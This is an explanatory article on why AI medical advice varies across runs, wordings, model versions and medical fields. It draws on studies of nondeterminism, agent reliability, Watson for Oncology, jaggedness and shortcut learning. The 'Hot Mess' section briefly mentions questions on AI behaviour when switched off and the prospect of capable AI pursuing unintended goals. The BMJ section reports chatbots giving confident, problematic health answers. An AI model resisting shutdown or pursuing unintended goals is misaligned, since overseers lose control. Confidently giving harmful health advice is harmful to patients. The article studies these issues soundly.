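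The AI company instead attributes the variation to how many users' requests the server processes together. To save time, a server groups requests from several users into a batch. Each part of the chip can handle its own sums from start to finish when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave parts of the chip idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, spreads them across the chip and combines the results. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, which changes the rounding. In a second demonstration, multiplying a row of numbers alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows.

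The number of people using the server at that moment can affect the arithmetic in Mrs. Hale's case, and her doctor can neither see nor control how many there are. What those people write does not affect her case.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

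Both versions are true, so a count of different texts exaggerates how often the content conflicts. A tiny rounding error can change the chosen token only where the two leading scores are almost equal, and is very unlikely to reverse a lead of 2.0 to 1.6. But a long answer contains many choices, and some are likely to be near-ties. Once one of those choices changes, the model continues from different text, and the recommendation at the end may change too. The Feynman test doesn't measure how often this happens with medical advice.

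The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix also made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that developers added the fix to SGLang, a widely available program for running LLMs, later the same month. In the ordinary mode, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials. In the new mode, every prompt tested produced only one output. The average slowdown was about 34%. The developers also added a seed for each request, so that users could repeat an answer exactly even at a temperature above 0. The new mode did not yet support models that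 send each token through only part of the network, such as DeepSeek-V3, or models spread over more than two chips without further changes. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for finding faults and reproducing results, because it was slower.

Engineers know how to solve the rounding problem, at a price that a hospital might pay but a provider with millions of users might not. Solving it would make the advice repeatable but no better. If chemotherapy is right for Mrs. Hale but the system scores it 1.6 and the alternative 2.0, the system is wrong on 60% of runs at temperature 1 and on all of them at temperature 0. Her doctor would also no longer see the answers vary, which was the only visible sign that the choice was close.

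Rabanser and colleagues found that users could not set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The team therefore ran those models with the providers' standard settings.

### A different model under the same name

A doctor who chooses a model by name may not get the same model each time, because one name can cover several variants, and software called a router may choose between them. GPT-5.2, for example, had two variants in the South Korean cancer study.

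Suppose one variant always recommends surgery for Mrs. Hale, the other always recommends chemotherapy, and the router sends 70% of questions to the first. Two answers will agree 58% of the time. To someone who sees only the answers, this looks almost exactly like a single model choosing at random at a temperature of 0.5. Fixing the rounding or lowering the temperature would not make the answers more consistent, because each variant already gives the same answer every time.

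Answers can also change over time when a provider replaces a model with a newer version or changes the standing instructions that the software places in front of every question. If the old version always recommended surgery and the new one always recommends chemotherapy, a tester who asks ten times in one afternoon will get the same recommendation every time, while a tester who asks ten times over two months may get an even split. Moving an unchanged model to new equipment could have a smaller effect. Thinking Machines Lab warns that another type of chip or version of the software may round numbers differently.

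Such a change may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5's odd first round in the cancer study. Outsiders generally can't tell how much of the variation on consumer websites comes from routing and replacement, because providers control the relevant information. A tester can narrow it down by requesting a fixed, dated version where a programming interface offers one, and by asking the same questions both within an hour and weeks apart. If the answers vary only across weeks, the system has probably changed.

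### Why rewording can move an answer

A doctor who rewords Mrs. Hale's case may get different advice, even from the same model with no random choices or rounding differences. This happens because of how developers train LLMs.

In the main stage of training, the model reads a text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it reduces the sum of

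−log P(next token | all the text before it)

over a vast collection of writing. Each term involves one stretch of text. No term compares the model's answers to two versions of the same question, so nothing in the formula requires them to match.

Different phrasings of a question often get the same answer, because texts with the same meaning tend to have similar continuations, and a model that picks up on this predicts better. But phrasing also helps predict what comes next. A question in capital letters on an internet forum usually gets a different sort of reply from a specialist's referral note, even when the medical facts are the same. A model that ignored the difference would be worse at predicting text, so training rewards some sensitivity to wording. Developers can reduce this sensitivity in later stages of training, for instance by using many phrasings of the same question, but they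 can't cover every way a doctor might describe a patient.

Suppose that, in the softmax example, the note-style version, "pancreatic head mass, female, 66", lowers the score for surgery from 2.0 to 1.7 and raises the score for chemotherapy from 1.6 to 1.9. At temperature 1, the chance of surgery falls from 60% to 45%, which a tester might not notice without dozens of runs. At temperature 0, the advice switches from surgery every time to chemotherapy every time. Lowering the temperature reduces variation between repeated runs, but it can make the effect of wording more abrupt.

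Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect on agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and compared the success rate with that for the original wording. On one set of tasks, handling airline customers' requests, the success rates of most leading models fell only slightly. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files, several models did markedly worse. Most of them coped well when the researchers injected tool errors with a probability of 20%, so rewording a task could reduce an agent's performance more than tool failures did.

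The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how much freedom a task allows. An airline request leads to a few permitted actions, however the customer words it. In an open research task, a slightly different reading of the question can start a different search, and each later step builds on what that search found. By this reasoning, a system that searches the medical literature before advising on Mrs. Hale could be more sensitive to wording than one that picks from a list of five treatments, though the study included no medical tasks.

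Their measure probably understates the problem because, like Joshi's, it compares averages. It also treats any overall improvement as no change.

### Are more capable models steadier?

Whether inconsistency disappears as models improve has to be measured. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but existing models are too far from that point for this to settle the question.

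Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24, such as wrong answers in the key.

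Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while the combined score for reliability improved only a little. Progress was moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Even agents using the leading models solved many tasks in some of their five attempts but not all. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones from the same period. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its behavior can vary more. Their scoring may also contribute, since it counts a model that always fails a task as consistent. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score for that task falls from 0.64 to 0. If the success rate then reaches 90%, the score returns to 0.64. A better model can therefore look less consistent because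 it sometimes solves tasks it used to fail. The researchers give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks.

Some of the variation came from outside the models. The team set the temperature to 0 where it could and attributed the remaining differences to causes such as rounding and batch size. But the reasoning models ran at their standard settings, which may include random choice, and a web page can change between attempts. The airline results rest on only 26 tasks. The team also used only one set of supporting software for each type of task, and the agents might have been more consistent with different software.

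The results suggest that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable warning of failure. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. On GAIA, they were not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they got wrong, and some of the latest were worse. On the airline tasks, this ability had generally improved, but most models' stated confidence was still no better than a random guess at identifying failures.

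In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues, working in a research programme run by Anthropic, asked what share of a model's errors comes from variance and what share from bias. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all from 2025 and since superseded. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system would behave in situations such as being switched off. For most tests, they collected at least 30 answers per question, compared with the Princeton team's five.

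The researchers first sorted the questions by the average amount the model wrote before it answered. The variance share rose with length in every type of task. Models write more about hard questions, so difficulty alone could have explained the rise. The researchers therefore compared runs of the same question, setting those with longer-than-usual reasoning against those with shorter-than-usual reasoning. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

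When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting for how much working a model may do, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is evidence against telling models to think less. Long reasoning that a user asks for appears to differ from long reasoning that a model drifts into. A model may write at length on a particular run because it has started down an unpromising path or keeps going back and forth between two answers.

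The effect of model size on consistency depended on the question. Larger versions of Qwen3 were more accurate throughout, and their remaining errors on easy general-knowledge questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Separately, they trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point on a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

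Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its answers change less often. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its total error is 0.40 and variance accounts for 25% of it. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, so its total error is 0.10 and variance accounts for 60% of it. The larger model gives steadier answers because its variance is lower, and its total error is a quarter as large. Variance's share rose only because bias fell by more.

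### The dispute over the "hot mess"

Beyond repeatability, Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by behaving erratically. They originally called the variance share "incoherence" and took its rise as a sign that future failures might resemble industrial accidents.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 forum post, a writer using the name RobertM objects that the share of error due to variance is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never errs, but it scores as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. The objection is sound. An excellent adviser and a terrible one can both have a high variance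 share, and that share doesn't show whether the reasoning within any single answer is consistent.

RobertM also argues that the paper stresses the few experiments in which larger models had a higher variance share, although in most experiments the share stayed the same or fell. RobertM softened this claim after a commenter pointed out that the results went in both directions. That leaves the two sides closer than the title suggests, since the researchers describe the relationship between model size and variance share as inconsistent in their summary.

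Other critics question whether the data show that longer reasoning itself makes answers less consistent. Even when the answers compared are all to the same question, the question may explain the result. Perhaps a short argument about Mrs. Hale's tumour can plausibly support only chemotherapy, while a longer one can include enough considerations to support either treatment. Longer answers would then vary more whichever model wrote them. The published experiments fit this explanation as well as the idea that models' reasoning deteriorates when it goes on too long. An experiment that changed only the length of reasoning would help to separate the two explanations. The closest thing to one, the test of reasoning budgets, mostly found that more reasoning made answers slightly more consistent.

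Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. In the first, a long record states early on that Mrs. Hale has severe heart failure, but this no longer influences the model's output by the time it makes a recommendation. In the second, the record doesn't mention her heart and the model never requests the information. In the third, the model takes the heart failure into account and still wrongly recommends surgery. Each failure would need a different remedy. Repeating the key fact just before the decision might correct the first, and prompting the model to request missing information might correct the second. The critic who proposed these tests expects lost information to account for most of the variance, but has no data to support this prediction. The criticism may not apply to the second failure, because a model that never asks about the heart may make the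 same mistake on every run, and the error would then count as bias rather than variance. Still, the criticism is right that the variance share doesn't show why answers differ.

A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post, accepting that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and offering "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description. The commenter said the team had not studied other senses of the word, such as how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one answer are related. The commenter also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for the safety of future AI, and promised a revision.

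The revision changed the wording more than the argument. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and in the accompanying blog post Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where they had earlier written "evidence". They name the link with long tasks as their most robust finding and include a paragraph on the limits of the method. They kept the comparison with industrial accidents and a caption stating that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors.

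Despite the criticism, the link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors holds up as an observation, since it appeared in several models and very different tasks. It could help a doctor who can see how much a model wrote. An unusually long chain of reasoning about Mrs. Hale would be a reason to ask again, whether the cause lies in the model or in her case. The general claim that larger models are less coherent does not hold up. Together with the Princeton results, the evidence supports the more modest conclusion that models have become more accurate much faster than they have become repeatable. A hospital that installs a more capable model therefore can't assume that the advice will change less often.

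## Why does good performance in one field fail to carry over to the next?

Chatbots answer some kinds of health question better than others. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) summarizes a study published in its journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The researchers rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

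The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how often problems occur. It may also have distorted the comparison between topics. With only ten questions per topic, a few leading ones could make the chatbots look weak on nutrition. The form of the question clearly mattered, since open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

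Answer quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots, all of which are now out of date. They may share a weakness in nutrition because they learned from similar material, or the nutrition questions may have been harder. The chatbots wrote confidently throughout and refused only two of the 250 questions, so a patient could not have identified the weak topics from the tone of the answers.

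### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, an older system, performed differently across fields that are much closer to each other. Hospitals in Asia and the United States tried it in the 2010s to propose treatments for cancer patients. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system, which was not an LLM, combined a knowledge base with text processing and a little machine learning. The knowledge base drew mainly on American treatment guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson sorted the treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

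Researchers tested Watson by measuring concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice agreed with the choice of the hospital's own specialists. Most studies counted it as agreement if the specialists chose a treatment that Watson listed "for consideration". Wu and colleagues found concordance rates from 23% to 96% across 26 studies.

Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported one of the highest rates of agreement between Watson and specialists, from a hospital in Bengaluru, India. Several of the authors worked for IBM. The hospital's specialists also reviewed again the cases on which they and Watson had disagreed, to allow for treatments that had become available since the first decision. This was sensible, but it could only raise the rate, because nobody reviewed the agreements again.

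*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) and *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) report tests of Watson at the same South Korean hospital. A fourth study, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, comes from Shanghai. The "recommended" figures below for India and Shanghai come from Wu and colleagues.

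| Cancer and place | Patients | Specialists' choice was "recommended" | Specialists' choice was "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, India | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Colon and rectum, Shanghai | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| Stomach, South Korea | 65 | 42% | 88% |
| Colon and rectum, South Korea | 69 | 46% | 87% |

The second-to-last column shows that the South Korean specialists chose one of Watson's preferred treatments for fewer than half of their patients, even though Watson looks about equally good everywhere in the last column.

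An AI system's agreement with doctors can vary by country, even for the same cancer. In *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), treatment at a Chinese hospital agreed with Watson's advice for only 12% of stomach-cancer patients, compared with 88% in South Korea. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the main causes of disagreement were how common each cancer is in China and which drugs are available there.

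Choi and colleagues listed the reasons for all 38 cases in which the specialists did not choose a "recommended" treatment. In 19 of them, the specialists wanted to give the drug S-1 alone after surgery, while Watson proposed other chemotherapy or added radiation. Doctors use S-1 routinely in South Korea but not in the United States. In three other cases, the patient refused a drug that the national insurance didn't cover.

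Many of these disagreements were not errors. Kim and colleagues checked the specialists' and Watson's choices against the American guidelines, which often allow several treatments for the same patient. The specialists' choices complied for 97% of the patients and Watson's for about 90%. Watson had learned a New York hospital's order of preference among acceptable options, which differed from the South Korean hospital's.

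An unchanged system can also perform worse when its surroundings change. Wu and colleagues report that after South Korea's insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, a newer class of medicine, in advanced bowel cancer, Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and its agreement with specialists on these patients fell from 64% to 20%.

Watson was also not consistently better at some diseases than at others. In Shanghai, agreement was 94% for stage II colon cancer but 72% for stage II rectal cancer, although the colon and rectum are adjoining parts of the bowel. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites Indian figures showing the reverse, with 81% for colon cancer and 93% for rectal cancer, though not for stage II alone. In Thailand, agreement on rectal cancer was 94% for past cases and 76% for new ones.

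The review contains a direct comparison of the two diseases in Mrs. Hale's example. In a German study, the old ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with specialists on 64.5% of 31 pancreatic cancers and 64.7% of 17 bile-duct cancers. With groups this small, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points, so the near-identical results don't prove that the model performs equally well on both diseases.

### Measuring jaggedness

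To compare performance across fields, a tester has to put different tests on one scale, since 60% may be a poor result on one test and an excellent one on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to measure a model against people. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, calculate for each task i

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

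where xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ the average human score and σᵢ the standard deviation of human scores. A value of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. The researchers suggest cutting off values beyond a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill cannot dominate the result. The list of values is the model's jaggedness profile. Its spread is the jaggedness index,

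J = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ the average of the values.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, people average 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, so its z-score was −1.02. With two tasks, the index J is half the distance between the z-scores, or about 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J was lower, at 0.91. It improved on both tests but gained more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been weak.

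The weak spot has since disappeared. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, has verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average. Morris and colleagues expect models to remain jagged but concede that this may be temporary.

The index depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. AIME entrants have already done well in earlier rounds, so the example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with strong students in mathematics but with ordinary people in the puzzles. If the mathematics comparison also used ordinary adults, the mathematics value would probably reach the limit of 3, and the model's index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0.

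The index also treats human unevenness as normal. Suppose specialists choose the best treatment in 80% of pancreatic cases, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and in 70% of bile-duct cases, with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 85% and 55% has values of 1 and −1.5, so its index is 1.25. Another model scores 70% and 50%. Both of its values are −2, so its index is 0 and it counts as perfectly smooth. But it is worse than the first model at both diseases, and Mrs. Hale's doctor would want to know that it scores 20 points lower on bile-duct cases than on pancreatic ones.

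Someone also has to decide what counts as a task. Morris and colleagues discuss dividing the field by mental abilities such as memory, by practical skills such as coding, or by what people use AI for. A profile with one entry for "medicine" would average the results for the two cancers and hide any difference between them. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the calculation on two tests, but a hospital would need a separate profile with many medical entries.

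### Uneven training material

An LLM learns more about subjects that take up more of its training text. Every token counts in training, so a disease with a thousand times as much text as another has about a thousand times as much influence on the model. Training to predict text also doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. If 90 web pages claim that a supplement builds muscle and 10 report trials in which it didn't, a model that predicts the text well will usually repeat the claim.

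In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested how the number of relevant training documents affects a model's accuracy. For each of many trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an older large open model, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to more than 55% on those with around 10,000. Because common facts might simply be easier, they also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell on questions that had been well covered, which is good evidence that the documents themselves made the difference.

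The amount written about a topic cannot by itself explain the *BMJ Open* results, since people write a great deal about nutrition and the chatbots did poorly on it. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* points to the quality of the writing, noting that vaccines and cancer have large, well-structured bodies of research. BMJ Group adds that chatbots learn from question-and-answer forums and social media, and that the scientific articles they learn from are typically limited to openly available ones, which are 30–50% of published studies. This is plausible, but the study did not examine training data. There is also plenty of false writing about vaccines, yet the chatbots did well on that topic, perhaps because developers had worked harder to correct errors there.

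Watson's gap was easier to identify than a gap in a commercial LLM, because people had compiled Watson's knowledge and others could check it for omissions, which is how the South Korean specialists could name S-1 as missing. A doctor treating a rare tumour cannot look up how many useful documents about it a commercial LLM was trained on.

### Rewards for answers a computer can check

After an LLM has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. Attempts are easiest to reward when a program can check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions, the program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The same method works for code, which a program can run.

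Automatic marking doesn't work for Mrs. Hale's treatment, because her doctors will learn how she fares only over months or years and will never see what would have happened under the other treatment. A program can mark multiple-choice exam questions about pancreatic cancer, so training on them could raise a model's exam results without improving its advice in cases that have no answer key.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained this way, with rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, faults that a check on the final answer does not penalise. After further training, the finished R1 model still did worse than DeepSeek's earlier general model at some other tasks, such as long role-play conversations.

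The experiment shows a large gain on checkable tasks, but not that such training makes a model worse at giving medical advice. Learning to reason through mathematics might even help. Morris and colleagues say only that the training may increase jaggedness. Their Gemini example cannot settle the question, because mathematics problems and visual puzzles both have answers that a program can check. A proper test would train two copies of a model, only one of them with automatically checked rewards, and compare them on checkable and uncheckable medical questions.

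### Shortcuts

A classifier can also score well by using a clue that has nothing to do with the disease. Training strengthens any feature that predicts the right label in the training data, whether it is a shadow on the lung or a mark left by the X-ray machine. A classifier that relies on the mark will pass a test on images from the same hospital and may fail elsewhere.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American sources. About 34% of the patients from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had pneumonia, compared with about 1% in a collection from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, so it could make a good guess about pneumonia without any information from the lungs.

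The team measured performance by the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. Ranking patients only by where their images came from gave 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. Patients and equipment in Indiana may have differed in other ways, so the network's use of image source as a shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

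During the pandemic, many developers made the problem worse by taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that classifiers trained this way looked accurate on images from the same collections but did much worse on images from new hospitals. The researchers traced the classifiers' output to text markers near the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as to the lungs.

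LLMs may learn similar clues from writing. For example, if worried-sounding messages in the training text came mostly from people with minor complaints, a model could learn to treat worry as a sign of a minor complaint. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) found that tone and stray spaces changed models' medical advice, which fits this explanation, although they did not trace the changes to the training text.

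### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes two clues fit the training data equally well, and a classifier may learn either one. Suppose that in a hospital's records, every large pancreatic tumour touches a vein and no small one does. One classifier learns to recommend chemotherapy first for large tumours, and another learns to recommend it for tumours that touch a vein. They give identical answers on all the hospital's cases. Then a patient arrives with a small tumour that touches a vein, and the first classifier recommends surgery while the second recommends chemotherapy.

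Researchers call training underspecified when the data and the test score do not determine which of several models the developer gets. Which one they get can depend on the random numbers that the network starts with. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only those random numbers. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results differed much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

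Models can disagree about individual patients even when the camera stays the same. Suppose two classifiers choose between two treatments and each is right for 90% of patients. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so they can disagree about anywhere from 0% of patients, if they make all the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never make the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of patients.

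*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives the name predictive multiplicity to cases where models with nearly the same accuracy make different predictions about the same person. It defines two measures, both of which compare the best available model with every other model that is nearly as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of these other models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change after switching to a single one of them. On data used to predict whether offenders would commit another crime, a large minority of people could get either prediction, depending on the model.

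Leading models also disagree about individual cases. In a 2026 test by Mitsuyama and colleagues, pairs of LLMs agreed on 79% of medical ethics dilemmas. The test doesn't isolate this cause, because models from different companies also differ in training data, size and later training. Repeating the retinal experiment with a leading LLM would mean training it several times from the beginning, which few organisations could afford.

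### Predicting the loss in use

A hospital can estimate how much harm a system's uneven performance will do without knowing what causes it. Gans, whose first model of jagged AI concerned what users can see, cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that looked similar. In a second paper, the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans asks when such a system will do worse in an organisation than on a public benchmark.

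A system's average performance depends on the mix of tasks. A benchmark uses one mix, and each organisation has its own. Gans argues that the loss in use exceeds the loss on the benchmark exactly when the organisation most often uses the system for the tasks the system handles worst. He calls this a predictable exposure effect, not noise.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Let eᵢ be the system's error rate on task i, bᵢ the task's share of the benchmark and wᵢ its share of the hospital's work. Then

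error in use − error on the benchmark = Σᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ) eᵢ

A system's error rate is higher in the hospital than on the benchmark when the tasks that are more common in the hospital tend to have high error rates. For example, a system that makes mistakes on 5% of pancreatic, 10% of liver and 40% of bile-duct cases would have a higher error rate in a hospital with a larger share of bile-duct cases, and smaller shares of the other two, than the benchmark.

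| | Pancreas | Liver | Bile duct | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 20% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Hospital A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 23.5% |
| Hospital B | 90% | 10% | 0% | 5.5% |

Both hospitals bought the same system because of the same benchmark score. Hospital A's error rate is about two and a half times the advertised rate, while Hospital B's is lower than advertised. If the developer halved the error on bile-duct cases, the error rate would fall by only 2 percentage points on the benchmark but by 10 at Hospital A. Gans also concludes that a public benchmark can hide the value of a targeted repair. He recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that organisations can reweight it for their own work. The theory is also relevant to whether an organisation should audit its own mix of tasks before committing to a system, and to when it should check the system's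 output.

The calculation assumes that the error rate for bile-duct cases is the same in the hospital as on the benchmark, which is not true for a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Watson's agreement on stomach cancer was 12% in one country and 88% in another, which shows how far a rate for a single category can shift, though much of that shift may have reflected differences in practice. The calculation also gives only an average. Hospital A can expect mistakes on 40% of its bile-duct cases, but it can't tell from this figure whether the advice for the next patient will be wrong.

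### Could a user find the pattern?

A doctor can act on an AI system's uneven performance only after finding a rule for where it occurs. This rule is easier to find for some of the four causes than for others, but the doctor usually can't tell which cause is responsible, and a network may use several mechanisms within a single task.

Because training material covers some subjects better than others, an AI system's reliability should vary by subject. The experiment by Kandpal and colleagues supports a rule that any doctor can apply, which is to be careful with AI advice on rare diseases. But the rule is rough, because it doesn't cover nutrition, where text is plentiful and often wrong, and doctors can't use it to tell which patients with a rare disease will get bad advice.

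Such a pattern can be clear in systems that follow written rules. Wu and colleagues describe Oncoguide, a Dutch program that applies treatment guidelines to bowel cancer. It agreed with specialists in 81% of cases, and in 92% of the remaining cases the guidelines contained no recommendation. A doctor can check whether the guidelines cover a case before using the program. Several studies of Watson found lower agreement for patients over about 70, and age is also easy to check. Cancer stage was a less useful guide, because agreement tended to rise in advanced lung cancer and fall in advanced bowel cancer.

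Training that rewards checkable answers should make models more reliable on tasks that have them. Before asking a model a question, a doctor can consider whether a program could have marked the answer. A program could mark a drug dose calculated from a patient's weight, but not a choice between two defensible treatments. This rule is reasonable but untested for medical advice, and doctors can overlook it when a model's results are impressive. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a model excel in one area may overestimate it in others.

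A shortcut also follows a rule, but one that a doctor is unlikely to look for. If a classifier relies on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, sorting its mistakes by age, sex or diagnosis may reveal nothing, while sorting them by X-ray machine might reveal the problem at once if the hospital has more than one machine and records which one took each image. A hospital whose images all carry the same marker cannot discover the problem from its own results. It would need to compare results with another hospital or cover the marker and run the images again.

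A simple rule is least likely when the cause is underspecification. The models may differ because of the random numbers at the start of training, and nothing in a patient's record corresponds to those numbers. There was a rule in the example with the two classifiers, which disagreed only about small tumours that touched a vein and large ones that did not. But when hundreds of features overlap in the training data, the disputed patients may share no such description. A developer could still find them by training several equally accurate models and marking every patient on whom the models disagree. This would warn Mrs. Hale's doctor about her case without providing a rule that explains it, and it would miss every patient about whom all the models make the same mistake.

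## Can feature attribution and counterfactuals explain two conflicting recommendations?

Suppose a classifier recommends chemotherapy first for Mrs. Hale and immediate surgery for another patient whose record looks much the same. Her doctor can use two kinds of tool to look for the detail that led to the difference. Feature attribution divides responsibility for one output among the parts of the input, such as the size of the tumour or the words of a scan report. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Both methods are post hoc, meaning people apply them to a finished system after it has produced its answer.

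Feature attribution and counterfactuals can sometimes identify the detail that led to different recommendations for two patients. They can't show whether that detail should matter, and they are of little use when the same model gives different answers to identical input.

### How the methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the recommendation for Mrs. Hale, the software makes many copies of her record, changes or deletes a few findings in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the findings, to the results, giving the most influence to the copies most like the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation. They apply only to patients similar to Mrs. Hale, and they can change if the software alters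 the copies differently, as *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a clinical review, warns.

LIME can expose a flaw in a classifier that its accuracy score does not show. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 92.4% accuracy. When LIME removed words from a post and put them back, the changes in probability showed that the classifier was relying on a quirk of that collection of posts. It would have failed on ordinary writing about religion.

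Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used method SHAP on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the findings are the players and the prediction is the payout.

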